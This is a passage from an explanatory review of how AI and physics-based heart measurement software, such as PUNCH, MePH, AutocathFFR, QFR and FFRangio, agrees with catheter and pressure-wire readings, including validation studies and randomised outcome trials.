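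The gap is about the right size to explain PUNCH's bias. At a bolus CFR of 3.29, the average in Gallinoro's patients, PUNCH's line predicts a reading of 2.84. Continuous thermodilution averaged 2.63, so PUNCH's reading would fall between the two averages, about 0.2 above the continuous one. On averages alone, the data fit the developers' explanation, and PUNCH could even read slightly high.

It fits much less well for individual patients. Bolus and continuous readings correlated at 0.40 in Gallinoro and colleagues' study, 0.37 (by ranks) in Fawaz and colleagues' and 0.28 in *Continuous vs Bolus Thermodilution to Assess Microvascular Resistance Reserve*. If PUNCH were free of the errors that affect bolus injections, its readings should correlate with bolus readings about as weakly as continuous readings do, but the correlation was 0.89. One explanation is that PUNCH and the bolus method share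 an error. For example, doctors inject the dye and the saline through the same guiding catheter, and a shared disturbance of the flow would make the two readings agree even if both were wrong.

Measuring the same patients with PUNCH, bolus injections and continuous infusion would test this directly. PUNCH's bias against the continuous readings should shrink towards zero or become slightly positive. *Invasive Coronary Assessment in Myocardial Ischemia with No Obstructive Coronary Arteries* reports that the catheter for continuous infusion lacked US Food and Drug Administration approval in 2023, a small obstacle for an American group. The continuous method also has no validated cut-offs of its own, as *Coronary Vascular (DYS) Function and Invasive Physiology Assessment* notes, so the comparison could show whether PUNCH measures flow correctly but not yet which patients are ill.

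### Narrow intervals and reproducibility

PUNCH's intervals were narrower than the variation among each patient's catheter readings. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that PUNCH is precise and potentially more reproducible than the invasive method.

The width of PUNCH's interval comes from a single analysis, whereas testing reproducibility requires a second set of films. A narrow interval can also be centered on the wrong value. If the catheter is right, a program with a bias of −0.31 gives values that are too low on average, even when its intervals are narrow.

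Thakur and colleagues propose that a low CFR with a narrow interval may support a diagnosis of small-vessel disease, while a wide interval should prompt another film or a catheter test. Suppose PUNCH gives a CFR of 1.8 with an interval of 1.7 to 1.9. Based on the limits of agreement in the 20 patients, the bolus reading could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.1. PUNCH's intervals would have to extend about 1.1 on either side of the estimate to contain 95% of the bolus readings. Some of that width would come from the catheter's error, but a doctor who saw only the narrow interval would not know that the bolus reading might be normal.

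### Who did the testing

Thakur and three other authors work for AngioInsight, a company that develops AI for heart disease, and declare equity in it. Two more authors, Brahmajee Nallamothu and Alberto Figueroa, work at the University of Michigan and also hold equity as consultants and co-founders. So the people who built the program and stand to gain if it works also ran the comparison, in patients from the founders' own university. This is normal for a first test of a new device, but it is a good reason to want someone else to run the next one, especially given how closely PUNCH agreed with such a noisy reference.

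PUNCH's developers acknowledge that they have not yet systematically studied how it fails in overlapping, branching or twisted arteries, and that they have tested it only in the left anterior descending artery. They say the right coronary artery would need separate calibration. They also call for larger studies at several hospitals to set diagnostic thresholds and to find out whether PUNCH's readings relate to treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

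Thakur and colleagues offer the clinical data on request, subject to institutional approval. An outside group could use the six transit times for each of the 20 patients to estimate the catheter's error, refit the line with a better δ and count how many bolus readings fall inside PUNCH's intervals.

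## Other comparisons with catheter measurements, from 24 patients to several hundred

PUNCH is one of many programs that researchers have compared with catheter measurements. The others estimate different quantities, using an arm cuff, ultrasound video, X-ray, CT scan or angiogram. The studies range in size from 24 patients at one hospital to 504 vessels at five hospitals.

### Stroke volume and filling pressure in 24 to 47 patients

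Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. Bikia, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing an inverse modeling approach with gradient boosting regression*, estimated it from age, sex, height, weight, cuff blood pressure and the speed at which the pulse travels from the neck to the thigh. Their model is a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They trained it on 9,996 simulated people and tested it, without further adjustment, in 24 patients at a hospital in Geneva. The reference was the heart's output measured by thermodilution.

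The correlation was 0.70, and the limits of agreement were −47 and 28 mL. The average stroke volume by catheter was 77 mL, so the software's estimate could be about 60% too low or a third too high. With the formulas used earlier, the 95% confidence interval is 0.41 to 0.86 for the correlation and −61 to −33 mL for the lower limit of agreement.

The software underestimated stroke volume by 9 mL on average, possibly because of its training data. It was trained on simulated people whose stroke volume averaged only 54 mL, and a trained model's estimates tend to fall closer to the training average. The simulated women were also as tall as the simulated men, at about 175 cm, while the women in the study averaged about 163 cm.

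The result depends heavily on three patients. Bikia and colleagues had complete data for 27 but excluded three whose blood pressure or pulse differed by more than 25% between the cuff measurement and the catheter procedure. With those three included, the correlation fell to 0.46 and the limits widened to −55 and 49 mL. The bias moved from −9.2 to −3.2 mL, so the software read about 45 mL too high on average in the three. There is a good reason to exclude them, because the software and the catheter were measuring the heart in different states. But Bikia and colleagues call the 25% threshold arbitrary, and a slightly different one could have changed the result a lot.

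The company Ultromics sells software that uses an ultrasound video to estimate the probability of heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a disease in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat but fills at too high a pressure. *Association of a Novel Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Model With Invasive Hemodynamics* (Hamid, Akerman and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with wedge pressure in 29 patients. The correlation was 0.14 at rest (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.49) and 0.16 during exercise.

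A low correlation was likely because the software estimates a probability, not a pressure, and because the patients came from trials that required a wedge pressure of at least 25 mmHg during exercise. That requirement narrows the range of pressures, which lowers the correlation.

Doctors treated the patients by making a small hole between the heart's two upper chambers to relieve the pressure. A month later, the wedge pressure during exercise had fallen by 7.4 mmHg on average. The software's average probability went from 74% to 67%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hamid and colleagues suggest that the software mainly detects lasting changes in the heart's structure. If so, doctors could not use it to follow a patient's filling pressure over weeks.

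Hamid and colleagues also report 86% accuracy, but this is 19 of 22 patients, after leaving out seven for whom the software's answer was "uncertain". Every patient had the disease, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They report 100% accuracy in the nine patients whose pressure was high only during exercise, but the published figures imply that this was five out of five, with the other four uncertain.

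Sachar, Latz and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive haemodynamic validation of an artificial intelligence echocardiographic tool*, tested the same model in 47 patients at the University of Chicago, 28 of whom had a catheter measurement during exercise. Of those 28, 20 had the disease. The model detected only six of them, a sensitivity of 30% (exact 95% confidence interval 12% to 54%), and wrongly flagged one of the eight patients without the disease.

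The two studies probably got different results largely because their patients differed. In the first, 20 of the 29 patients already had a high wedge pressure at rest. The Chicago patients had come to a clinic with suspected heart failure, and many had milder disease. Among all 47, the patients the software flagged had a median resting pressure of 20 mmHg, compared with 15 in the rest. A program can show high sensitivity in severely ill patients and still miss most of the people whose diagnosis is in doubt.

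### FFR in 32, 100 and 504 vessels

FFR is a better quantity for comparing studies, because several groups have tested angiogram-based estimates against the same repeatable pressure wire.

In *Physics-Informed Hemodynamic Modeling for Data-Free Prediction and Sparse-Data Assimilation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with two films of a narrowed artery, taken from different angles. A person outlines the vessel by hand, and a network trained on simulated arteries reconstructs its three-dimensional shape. A second network solves the equations of blood flow in that shape, without learning from any wire readings. They calculate the FFR from the pressure lost along the artery.

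The program uses a published average for blood velocity at maximal flow, 38.3 cm/s, instead of measuring flow in each patient. Pressure loss rises at least in proportion to velocity, and at most with its square. If a patient's velocity were 25% above the average, an FFR that would be 0.80 at the average velocity would actually be 0.75 if the loss rose in proportion, or 0.69 if it rose with the square. The software would not detect the difference.

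Even so, the estimates were close to the wire readings in 32 patients from one hospital in Chengdu, with a bias of −0.013 and limits of agreement of −0.075 and 0.049. The implied standard deviation of 0.03 is not much larger than the 0.02 between repeated wire readings. One reason may be that 23 of the 32 patients had an FFR above 0.80. Pressure losses are small in mild narrowings, so an error in velocity affects the estimate less.

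Kopanitsa, Metsker and Yakovlev (2025), in *An Integrated Pipeline for Coronary Angiography With Automated Lesion Profiling*, tested a more automatic program in 100 vessels at one centre in Russia. It finds the narrowing, measures the vessel's width along its length and estimates resting flow from how fast the dye advances. It multiplies this flow by a fixed factor to represent maximal flow, then adds up the pressure losses. Kopanitsa and colleagues had set the factor beforehand by fitting the program to wire readings in separate data. The friction loss in each short piece of artery is:

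friction loss = 8 × viscosity × flow × length ÷ (π × radius⁴)

Friction loss varies with the inverse fourth power of the radius, so reading the radius 10% too small raises the calculated loss by 52%. The program therefore depends on sharp, unobstructed films. The average error was 0.040 in 68 vessels with good images and 0.053 in 32 with poor ones. Of the ten vessels with errors of at least 0.12, seven were overlapped by another vessel or looked shorter than they were because of the camera angle, and four involved a branch.

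The table compares these two studies with Ben-Assa and colleagues' test of AutocathFFR, a program trained on wire readings. The intervals for accuracy use the exact method or a close approximation.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kopanitsa and colleagues | Ben-Assa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 32 | 100 | 504 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bias | −0.013 | −0.008 | 0.00 |
| Limits of agreement | −0.075 to 0.049 | −0.142 to 0.125 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
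| Correlation with the wire | 0.94 (concordance) | 0.89 (Pearson) | 0.59 (Pearson) |
| Same side of 0.80 as the wire | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| 95% confidence interval | 79% to 99% | 79% to 93% | 91% to 96% |

The limits of agreement are more than twice as wide in the largest study as in the smallest. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. Even allowing for the small sample of 32 patients, the lower limit for Chen and colleagues' program is probably between −0.095 and −0.055, which does not overlap with the range for Kopanitsa and colleagues' program (−0.165 to −0.119). The studies differ in both software and patients. Chen and colleagues excluded poor films and narrowings at a branch, which caused many of the worst errors in the Russian study.

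With limits of −0.142 and 0.125, a software reading of 0.85 could correspond to a wire reading of anything from about 0.73 to 0.99.

Part of the fall in correlation from 0.89 to 0.59 is due to the narrower spread of wire readings in Ben-Assa and colleagues' study. Half of the wire readings in the Russian study lay between 0.74 and 0.90, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in Ben-Assa and colleagues' study. The Russian program's expected correlation in the latter study's patients is about 0.7, by the formula given earlier for the effect of range.

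The accuracy Ben-Assa and colleagues reported is harder to explain. Among the 151 vessels with a wire FFR between 0.75 and 0.85, the standard deviation of the differences between the software and wire values was 0.08. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the threshold, the software should have been on the same side of 0.80 as the wire in about 62% of these vessels, but the reported figure is 91%.

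One possible explanation is that the software's readings tend to fall on the same side of 0.80 as the wire's but further from it, for instance 0.71 instead of 0.79, or 0.89 instead of 0.81. The software's readings in this group had a standard deviation of 0.09, three times that of the wire's, which is consistent with this explanation. Such software would be useful for deciding whether to treat but poor at measuring FFR. Ben-Assa and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and explaining it would require the individual readings.

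The paper also labels the limits of −0.15 and 0.15 a 95% confidence interval. The confidence interval for the average difference in 504 vessels would extend only about 0.007 on either side of zero.

### Software that only answers yes or no

Peters, Symons and colleagues, in *Diagnostic performance of a coronary CT angiography-based deep learning model*, tested a program that predicts from a CT scan only whether FFR is above 0.80. The study included 322 vessels from 275 patients at two Belgian hospitals, and 224 of the vessels had a wire FFR. The program correctly classified 186 of these (83%), with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82%.

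That accuracy depended on radiologists checking and correcting the path the software traced through each artery. Without their corrections, accuracy fell to 61%. Calling every vessel normal would have been right 70% of the time, because 156 of the 224 vessels had an FFR above 0.80.

When software gives only a yes-or-no answer, bias, limits of agreement and slope cannot be calculated, which rules out most of the methods described earlier. Calling a wire value of 0.79 normal counts as the same error as calling 0.60 normal. Here, 16 of the 18 missed cases were close to the threshold, which is reassuring, but this is known only because Peters and colleagues looked up the wire values.

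The study's size did help identify a cause of errors. The 61 false alarms were more common in arteries with a lot of calcium, which looks larger on a CT scan than it is. Each extra 100 points on the calcium score raised the odds of an error by roughly 20%.

The study also had two invasive references in 140 vessels: FFR and the instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR), a similar pressure ratio that does not need a drug. In 16 of these vessels, the two disagreed about whether the narrowing was significant. The software agreed with FFR in 11 of the 16, perhaps because it was trained on FFR readings.

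### Testing at other hospitals

Developers usually set aside some of their patients and test the finished model on them. This is an internal test, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. An external test uses patients from other hospitals.

Saito, Omae and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative estimation of pulmonary artery wedge pressure from chest radiographs*, trained a network on the X-rays of 748 patients at one hospital in Tokyo and tested it on another 188. The correlation with wedge pressure fell from 0.76 in the training patients to 0.62 in the test patients, and the limits of agreement widened from about ±9 to ±11 mmHg. The internal test alone showed that the network had partly learned peculiarities of its training images.

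The median wedge pressure was 11 mmHg, so limits of ±11 mmHg are very wide. With a correlation of 0.62, even a well-calibrated prediction from the X-ray reduces the uncertainty about a patient's pressure by only about a fifth.

The average difference in the test group was close to zero (−0.05 mmHg), but the software underestimated high pressures. It estimated 24 mmHg for one man whose wedge pressure was 44 mmHg. Saito and colleagues point out that few training patients had pressures of 30 mmHg or more. If 3% of patients have pressures that high, a study of 12 patients would probably include none.

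*AI-Enabled Accurate Non-Invasive Assessment of Pulmonary Hypertension Progression via Multi-Modal Echocardiography* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MePH, a model that estimates the average pressure in the lung artery from heart ultrasound. The data came from 1,237 patients at 12 Chinese hospitals, all of whom had a catheter measurement. Four hospitals supplied 1,000 patients, with 800 used for training, 100 for adjusting the model and 100 for an internal test. The other eight supplied 237 patients for an external test, which is more demanding.

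| | Internal test (100 patients) | External test (237 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pressure at these hospitals | 33 mmHg | 52 mmHg |
| MePH's average error | 5.1 mmHg | 9.2 mmHg |
| Average error of ultrasound specialists | 9.6 mmHg | 10.3 mmHg |
| R², MePH | 0.83 | 0.62 |

At the training hospitals, MePH's error was almost half that of the specialists, who used a standard formula. At the new hospitals, it was only 11% smaller than theirs. Results from the training hospitals alone would have greatly overstated the benefit of using MePH elsewhere.

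The error was larger partly because the patients were sicker. As a share of the typical pressure, it rose only from 15% to 18%. The ultrasound machines also differed. Philips machines produced 73% of the images from the four original hospitals and General Electric machines 16%, but most of the external patients had a General Electric scan. The average error was 9.8 mmHg with General Electric and 7.6 mmHg with Philips. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the machine from the effects of severity and hospital.

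The patients' diseases differed too. Old blood clots in the lungs were the cause in 385 of the original 1,000 patients but in none of the external ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues report average errors of 8.1 mmHg for the 127 external patients whose disease had no known cause and 6.3 mmHg for the 57 born with a heart defect. The overall average was 9.2 mmHg, so the average error for the other 53 must have been nearly 15 mmHg. Most of them had connective tissue disease, which was uncommon in the training data.

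AutocathFFR had an accuracy of 94% in both the United States and Israel, but its differences from the wire varied more in the United States. Their standard deviation was 0.09 in the 200 American vessels and 0.07 in the 304 Israeli ones, which gives limits of agreement of about ±0.18 and ±0.14. The software's readings varied almost twice as much in the American vessels (0.11 against 0.06), although the wire readings varied by similar amounts. The 297 Israeli patients had also appeared in an earlier paper, so only the 199 American patients were new evidence.

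External tests against a catheter remain rare in some fields. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (Murray, Temperley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of software that judges from ultrasound how well the heart fills. Some of the largest, including one with 28,986 examinations, used doctors' grading of the same kind of scan as the reference instead of a catheter. Such studies test whether software can reproduce doctors' judgements, including their mistakes. The review found little prospective, multi-hospital testing against catheters.

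### Counting vessels or patients

FFR studies usually count vessels, because doctors decide on treatment one vessel at a time. But vessels from the same patient are not independent. If each patient contributes m measurements, and the errors within a patient have a correlation of c, then n measurements carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

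For the 108 MRI measurements from 13 patients described earlier, m is 8.3. If c is 0.5, they give about as much information as 23 independent measurements.

The problem is much smaller in the FFR studies. Kopanitsa and colleagues treated 100 vessels from 92 patients as separate observations, which at worst provide as much information as roughly 90 independent ones. AutocathFFR's 504 vessels came from 496 patients.

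Peters and colleagues' analysis of what caused errors counted vessels with both an FFR and an iFR reading twice, so it included 462 comparisons from 275 patients. If c, the correlation between comparisons from the same patient, is 0.5, the 462 comparisons carry about as much information as 345 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should be about 16% wider.

Accuracy per vessel can also be higher than accuracy per patient. Suppose software is right about 87% of vessels, and a patient has narrowings in three vessels. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all three is 0.87³, or about 66%.

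### Time between the image and the catheter

A delay matters more when the software estimates stroke volume or filling pressure, which can change within minutes, than when it estimates a narrowing, which usually changes over months or years.

Any change in a patient's condition between the two measurements limits how closely the software can match the catheter. In the stroke volume study, the average blood pressure differed by 9 mmHg between the two settings, and by as much as 24 mmHg in one patient. For MePH, the ultrasound and catheter measurements were at most a day or two apart. Saito and colleagues did not take the X-ray and measure the wedge pressure at the same time, though the patients' treatment did not change in between.

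In the Chicago study, 25 of the 47 patients had at least 90 days between the ultrasound and the catheter measurement, and 14 had at least a year. Sachar and colleagues concluded that the software's performance was stable over these intervals because the difference in pressure between flagged and unflagged patients was similar in the smaller groups with shorter gaps. They did not report sensitivity for those groups, and some patients' disease may well have developed after the scan.

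In the CT study, the gap between the scan and the catheter measurement averaged 26 days, and the longest was 91. Peters and colleagues found no link between the length of the gap and errors, with an odds ratio of 1.000 per day and a confidence interval of 0.988 to 1.012. Over 30 days, that interval is compatible with odds of error from 30% lower to 43% higher. Angiogram-based FFR usually avoids this gap because doctors film the artery and insert the wire in the same procedure.

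### Blinding and excluded patients

Many of these programs need human help, and a helper who knows the wire reading could influence the result. Chen and colleagues outlined every artery by hand. In the AutocathFFR study, analysts marked the narrowing by hand in 26% of the vessels. Radiologists' corrections raised the CT program's accuracy from 61% to 83%.

Chen and colleagues had the strictest procedure. They chose the part of the artery to analyse, outlined it, calculated the FFR and locked the result before anyone compared it with the wire reading. A second person outlined all 32 arteries again without seeing the first outlines or the wire readings. In the AutocathFFR study, an independent laboratory did the analysis without access to the wire readings. The Belgian radiologists and the cardiologists who judged the angiograms were also blinded.

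Kopanitsa and colleagues do not mention blinding. Their program ran without manual changes in 93 vessels, and their rule was to use the first adequate film, so the operator had less room to influence the results. But two analyses succeeded only after the operator switched to a different camera angle, and an operator who knew the wire reading might choose the angle that agreed with it.

Excluding patients can improve the results even when everyone is blinded. Chen and colleagues began with 177 patients but studied only the right coronary artery, where most had no narrowing. Of the 44 who had a suitable narrowing and a wire reading, they excluded 12 because of poor images, a missing second view or a branch. In the next table, every case that the software could not handle counts as a failure.

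| Study | Correct among classified cases | Unusable images, unsuitable anatomy or uncertain answers | Correct among all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamid and colleagues | 19 of 22 (86%) | 10 | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 of 32 (94%) | 12 | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| Kopanitsa and colleagues | 87 of 100 (87%) | 9 | 87 of 109 (80%) |

This way of counting is harsh, because a doctor can still use the wire when the software gives no answer. But it better reflects how often a patient would be spared the wire, which is the main reason for developing the software.

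Some studies also exclude certain patients from the start. Ben-Assa and colleagues left out patients with heavy calcium, very twisted arteries or several narrowings in a row, and Saito and colleagues left out patients with lung disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes a prospective test in which another angiogram-based FFR program had an accuracy of 87.7% but a sensitivity of only 76.8%. The test excluded patients who had had a heart attack in the previous 72 hours, so the result may not apply to them.

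Peters and colleagues included only patients whose CT scan showed a narrowing of at least 50% and who then had a wire measurement within three months. People whose scans look normal rarely have that measurement, so the study could not measure how often the software would miss a significant narrowing in them.

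## Randomised trials that follow patients treated on the measurement

A wrong FFR does harm mainly by changing the treatment, which is usually a stent at 0.80 or below and medicines alone above it. Agreement studies don't measure that harm, but a randomised trial can. Researchers randomly assign patients to have FFR computed by software or measured with a pressure wire, doctors treat them according to the result, and the trial compares deaths, heart attacks and unplanned procedures between the groups. This avoids the problem of an imperfect reference, because the trial doesn't have to assume that either reading is correct.

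Since software is easier to use than a wire, these trials usually test whether patient outcomes with the software are acceptably close to those with the wire, not whether they are better. Before the trial starts, the researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest excess of events they would accept with the software. The software is judged non-inferior if the confidence interval for the excess lies entirely below the margin.

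### Three large trials

FAVOR III Europe tested quantitative flow ratio (QFR), an estimate of FFR from angiograms, using software from the Dutch company Medis. In *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve for guiding percutaneous coronary intervention*, Andersen, Sejr-Hansen and colleagues expected 6.7% of patients in both groups to die, have a heart attack or need an unplanned procedure to reopen or bypass an artery within a year. They set the non-inferiority margin at 3.4 percentage points, in line with two earlier trials comparing FFR with iFR, a pressure ratio measured without a drug.

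The trial, whose results were published in 2024, enrolled 2,000 patients at 34 hospitals in 11 countries. Within one year, 67 of the 1,008 patients in the QFR group (6.7%) had an event, compared with 41 of the 992 in the wire group (4.2%). According to TCTMD's *QFR No Match for FFR in Guiding Revascularizations* (2024), the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events over time, was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.41). The difference in event rates was 2.5 percentage points (90% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.2). The upper end of that interval is above the margin, so the trial did not show that QFR was non-inferior. The lower end is above zero, which is evidence that QFR was worse.

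ALL-RISE, reported in March 2026, tested FFRangio, a program from CathWorks, in 1,930 patients at 59 sites. The outcome was nearly the same, except that unplanned procedures counted only if there was a clinical reason for them. Doctors in the wire group could use FFR or a resting pressure ratio. Event rates were 6.9% with FFRangio and 7.1% with the wire (Al Asnag, 2026, *ALL-RISE*). Heart attacks were less common with FFRangio (1.6% against 2.5%) and deaths slightly more common (2.3% against 2.1%), but neither difference was significant.

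A third trial, FAST III, tested Pie Medical's vessel FFR (vFFR) at 37 European sites. *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (2026) reports almost identical event rates in the trial's two groups.

| Trial | Software | Patients | Events, software | Events, wire | Upper end of the excess | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR | 2,000 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.4 points | Failed |
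| FAST III | vFFR | 2,211 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.2 points | 3.0 points | Passed |
| ALL-RISE | FFRangio | 1,930 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 2.1 points | 3.5 points | Passed |

These margins are generous. The ALL-RISE researchers expected an event rate of 7.5%, so they would have accepted a true rate of almost 11% with the software. The result was much better than that, but it is still compatible with about two extra events per 100 patients.

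The limitations of ALL-RISE include the sponsor's involvement in choosing and monitoring sites, the exclusion of patients with higher-risk anatomy, and follow-up of only a year, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026). As in the other two trials, doctors and patients also knew which method was used.

### How much of each program is AI

All three programs reconstruct the artery in three dimensions from angiograms and then calculate FFR with flow formulas. Unlike AutocathFFR, none of them predicts FFR from patterns learned from wire readings, according to their published descriptions.

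QFR uses fluid dynamics equations to calculate pressure loss from the shape of the vessel and the speed of the blood. A trained operator picks two frames from different angles, checks the outline of the vessel and counts how many frames the dye takes to travel along it, which gives the speed. vFFR uses a formula for the energy lost to friction and to turbulence beyond the narrowing, with coefficients fitted to data. *Current and Future Applications of Computational Fluid Dynamics in Coronary Artery Disease* explains that vFFR estimates blood speed from the patient's resting blood pressure and the shape of the vessel.

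FFRangio uses the most AI of the three. NewYork-Presbyterian's *NEJM Study Proves AI-Based FFR Tool Assesses Coronary Stenosis* describes AI-guided computation that builds the three-dimensional model. FFRangio calculates the FFR with what *Coronary Stenosis Physiology and Novel Technologies* calls a lumped-element model, which treats the coronary tree like an electrical circuit, with each stretch of artery as a resistance.

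The success of FFRangio is therefore evidence for methods in which AI finds the arteries and models their shape, and a physical calculation then gives the FFR. It is only indirect evidence for software that estimates FFR straight from the angiogram. The American College of Cardiology says that such software still needs prospective validation and proof of clinical benefit.

### What the agreement studies had suggested

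Little in earlier studies suggested that QFR would do worse than the others. Its limits of agreement with the wire were almost the same as vFFR's, yet the two programs had opposite trial results. *Angiography-Based Fractional Flow Reserve* reports that in two multicentre studies QFR differed from the wire by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, giving limits of agreement of −0.13 and 0.11. QFR and the wire fell on the same side of 0.80 in 87% of cases in one study and 93% in the other. For vFFR, the largest prospective study before the trial found limits of −0.12 and 0.13 and a correlation of 0.74.

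In 301 patients, FFRangio had a correlation of 0.80 with the wire, an accuracy of 92%, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, according to *Cutting-Edge Coronary Imaging Guiding CABG*. If that sensitivity and specificity had held in ALL-RISE, where doctors in the wire group put stents in 35.4% of narrowings, FFRangio would have led to stents in about 39%, but the actual figure was 44.3%. Part of the gap may come from the resting pressure ratios that some doctors used in the wire group, or from decisions that didn't follow the reading.

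Earlier results had hinted at this. *Coronary angiography* reports that in the same 301 patients FFRangio read lower than the wire in the right coronary and circumflex arteries, but not in the left anterior descending artery. Its specificity was about 85% in the first two arteries and 99% in the left anterior descending, a difference that is not visible in the overall accuracy of 92%.

Accuracy also depends on which patients a study includes. *Angiography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* describes an FFR program for CT scans that was right in 82% of cases overall but only 46% of those with a wire FFR between 0.70 and 0.80.

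### Why QFR might have done worse

QFR may have missed narrowings that needed treatment. In *Coronary revascularisation deferral based on quantitative flow ratio or fractional flow reserve*, Andersen, Holm and colleagues studied patients whose intermediate narrowings all measured above 0.80 and were therefore left untreated. Events occurred in 24 of 433 such patients in the QFR group (5.6%) and 14 of 511 in the wire group (2.8%), an adjusted hazard ratio of 2.07 (1.07 to 4.03). When they counted only QFR readings above 0.85, the rate in the QFR group fell to 4.1%, as expected if the missed narrowings were close to the cut-off.

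This evidence is weaker than the main result. Each method selected its own group of untreated patients, so randomisation no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Only 13 patients later had an unplanned procedure on a narrowing that doctors had left alone, nine of them in the QFR group. Doctors may also have been quicker to re-examine patients they knew had gone untreated because of an experimental method. Untreated patients account for only 10 of the 26 extra events in the QFR group.

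Another possibility is that QFR led to too many stents. The median reading was 0.81 with QFR and 0.84 with the wire. Doctors treated intermediate narrowings in 54.4% of the QFR group and 45.8% of the wire group, and implanted 823 stents in the QFR group and 650 in the wire group. Stents can cause heart attacks, which occurred in 3.7% of the QFR group and 2.0% of the wire group.

Extra stents can't fully explain the extra events in the QFR group, though. That group had 173 more stents and 26 more events, so about one extra stent in seven would have had to cause an event within a year. With FFRangio, the share of narrowings treated was also a quarter higher, but there were no more events. *Angiography-derived versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled these three trials and a smaller one and found 24% more treatment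 with software.

The operators' use of the software is a more plausible explanation. In *Repeatability and quality assessment of QFR in the FAVOR III Europe trial*, Kristensen, Holm and colleagues had a central laboratory reanalyse 1,191 of the trial's vessels without knowing the first results. The limits of agreement between the two QFR readings were −0.26 and 0.29, and the readings fell on the same side of the cut-off in only 72% of vessels. If the two readings were equally noisy, each had an error with a standard deviation of about 0.10. In the earlier studies, the difference between QFR and the wire had a standard deviation of only 0.06, which included the wire's error as well. QFR was therefore probably much less precise in the trial than its validation had suggested.

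The laboratory's median reading was 0.84, the same as the median in the wire group, while the operators' was 0.81. Careful analysis might therefore have avoided many of the extra stents. But each operator had to submit at least 15 practice analyses and got feedback after every case, and the laboratory rated only 8% of the operators' analyses as poor or very poor. Software that gives such variable readings after this much training would probably do no better in ordinary hospitals.

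The formulas may also be at fault. Collet, Ikeda and Mizukami, in *The pressure wire holds its ground*, point out that QFR ignores differences between patients' small vessels, which affect flow through a narrowing. The same objection applies at least as strongly to vFFR, which doesn't measure the speed of the dye but still passed its trial.

Finally, chance may have exaggerated the difference. If QFR and the wire were equally safe, a gap this large would turn up in about one trial in 80. That is unlikely, but the wire group's event rate in FAVOR III Europe was unusually low at 4.2%, while the QFR group's rate was exactly what the planners had expected. Wire groups in the other two trials had rates of 7.1% (ALL-RISE) and 7.5% (FAST III), though ALL-RISE had more patients with diabetes and FAST III counted any repeat procedure.

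Andersen, Holm and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve*, report two-year event rates of 9.7% with quantitative flow ratio and 7.4% with fractional flow reserve, with a hazard ratio of 1.34 (0.98 to 1.81). During the second year, 3.2% of patients in each group had an event. The first year's gap might have arisen because missed narrowings caused events early, or it might have been partly due to chance.

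The pooled results are inconclusive. Zhong and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.07 (0.91 to 1.27) across all four trials, using the two-year results of FAVOR III Europe. Their one-year analysis gave 0.97, but it left out FAVOR III Europe, even though that trial's one-year results were available. Combining the one-year results of the three large trials gives about 1.12 (0.92 to 1.36). Treatment guided by software could be slightly safer than treatment guided by the wire or appreciably worse, and this may differ between products.

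### How agreement and outcomes can come apart

Only patients whose treatment changes can have a different outcome because of the measurement. Roughly:

difference in event rates = share of patients treated differently × extra risk for each of them

Suppose the software and the wire lead to different treatment in 15% of patients, and following the software raises the risk of an event by 5 percentage points in each of those patients. The event rates then differ by 0.75 points, well within a margin of 3.5. The difference would exceed the margin only if the added risk were more than about 23 points, so a trial can succeed even if the software is often wrong.

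A wrong reading is more likely to change treatment when the wire value is close to the cut-off. The next table gives the chance that unbiased software reads 0.80 or less when the wire reads above 0.80, assuming the differences are normally distributed. The first column of chances uses the spread of differences from QFR's validation studies, and the second uses the spread between the two QFR readings in FAVOR III Europe.

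| Wire FFR | Limits of agreement ±0.12 | Limits of agreement ±0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 37% | 44% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 14% |

With the narrower limits, treatment changes mostly for patients with an FFR near 0.80. A wrong decision also does the least harm there, because outcomes near the threshold are similar with and without immediate treatment, as Al Asnag notes. If few patients lie near the cut-off, even fairly wide limits will change few treatments. With the wider limits, the software would recommend a stent for about a quarter of patients with an FFR of 0.90, who have little to gain from one. Taylor and colleagues developed their quantile-regression limits partly in response to the disappointing trial results.

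By the same formula, misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the result of FAVOR III Europe. Even if QFR had led to the wrong treatment in 28% of patients, the rate at which its two readings disagreed, each of those patients would have needed an extra risk of about 9 percentage points to produce the 2.5-point difference between the groups, which is twice the wire group's total event rate.

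Wire-based methods show that a measurement can do well in trials despite disagreeing with the reference. In the American College of Cardiology's *FFR in Focus* (2026), the cardiologist Bon-Kwon Koo says that choosing FFR or a resting ratio, such as iFR, changes the treatment decision in nearly one patient in five. Trials nevertheless found iFR non-inferior to FFR at one year. But Andersen, Holm and colleagues mention that after five years, mortality was higher in patients treated on the basis of iFR. One year may be too short to detect the harm of treating the wrong patients.

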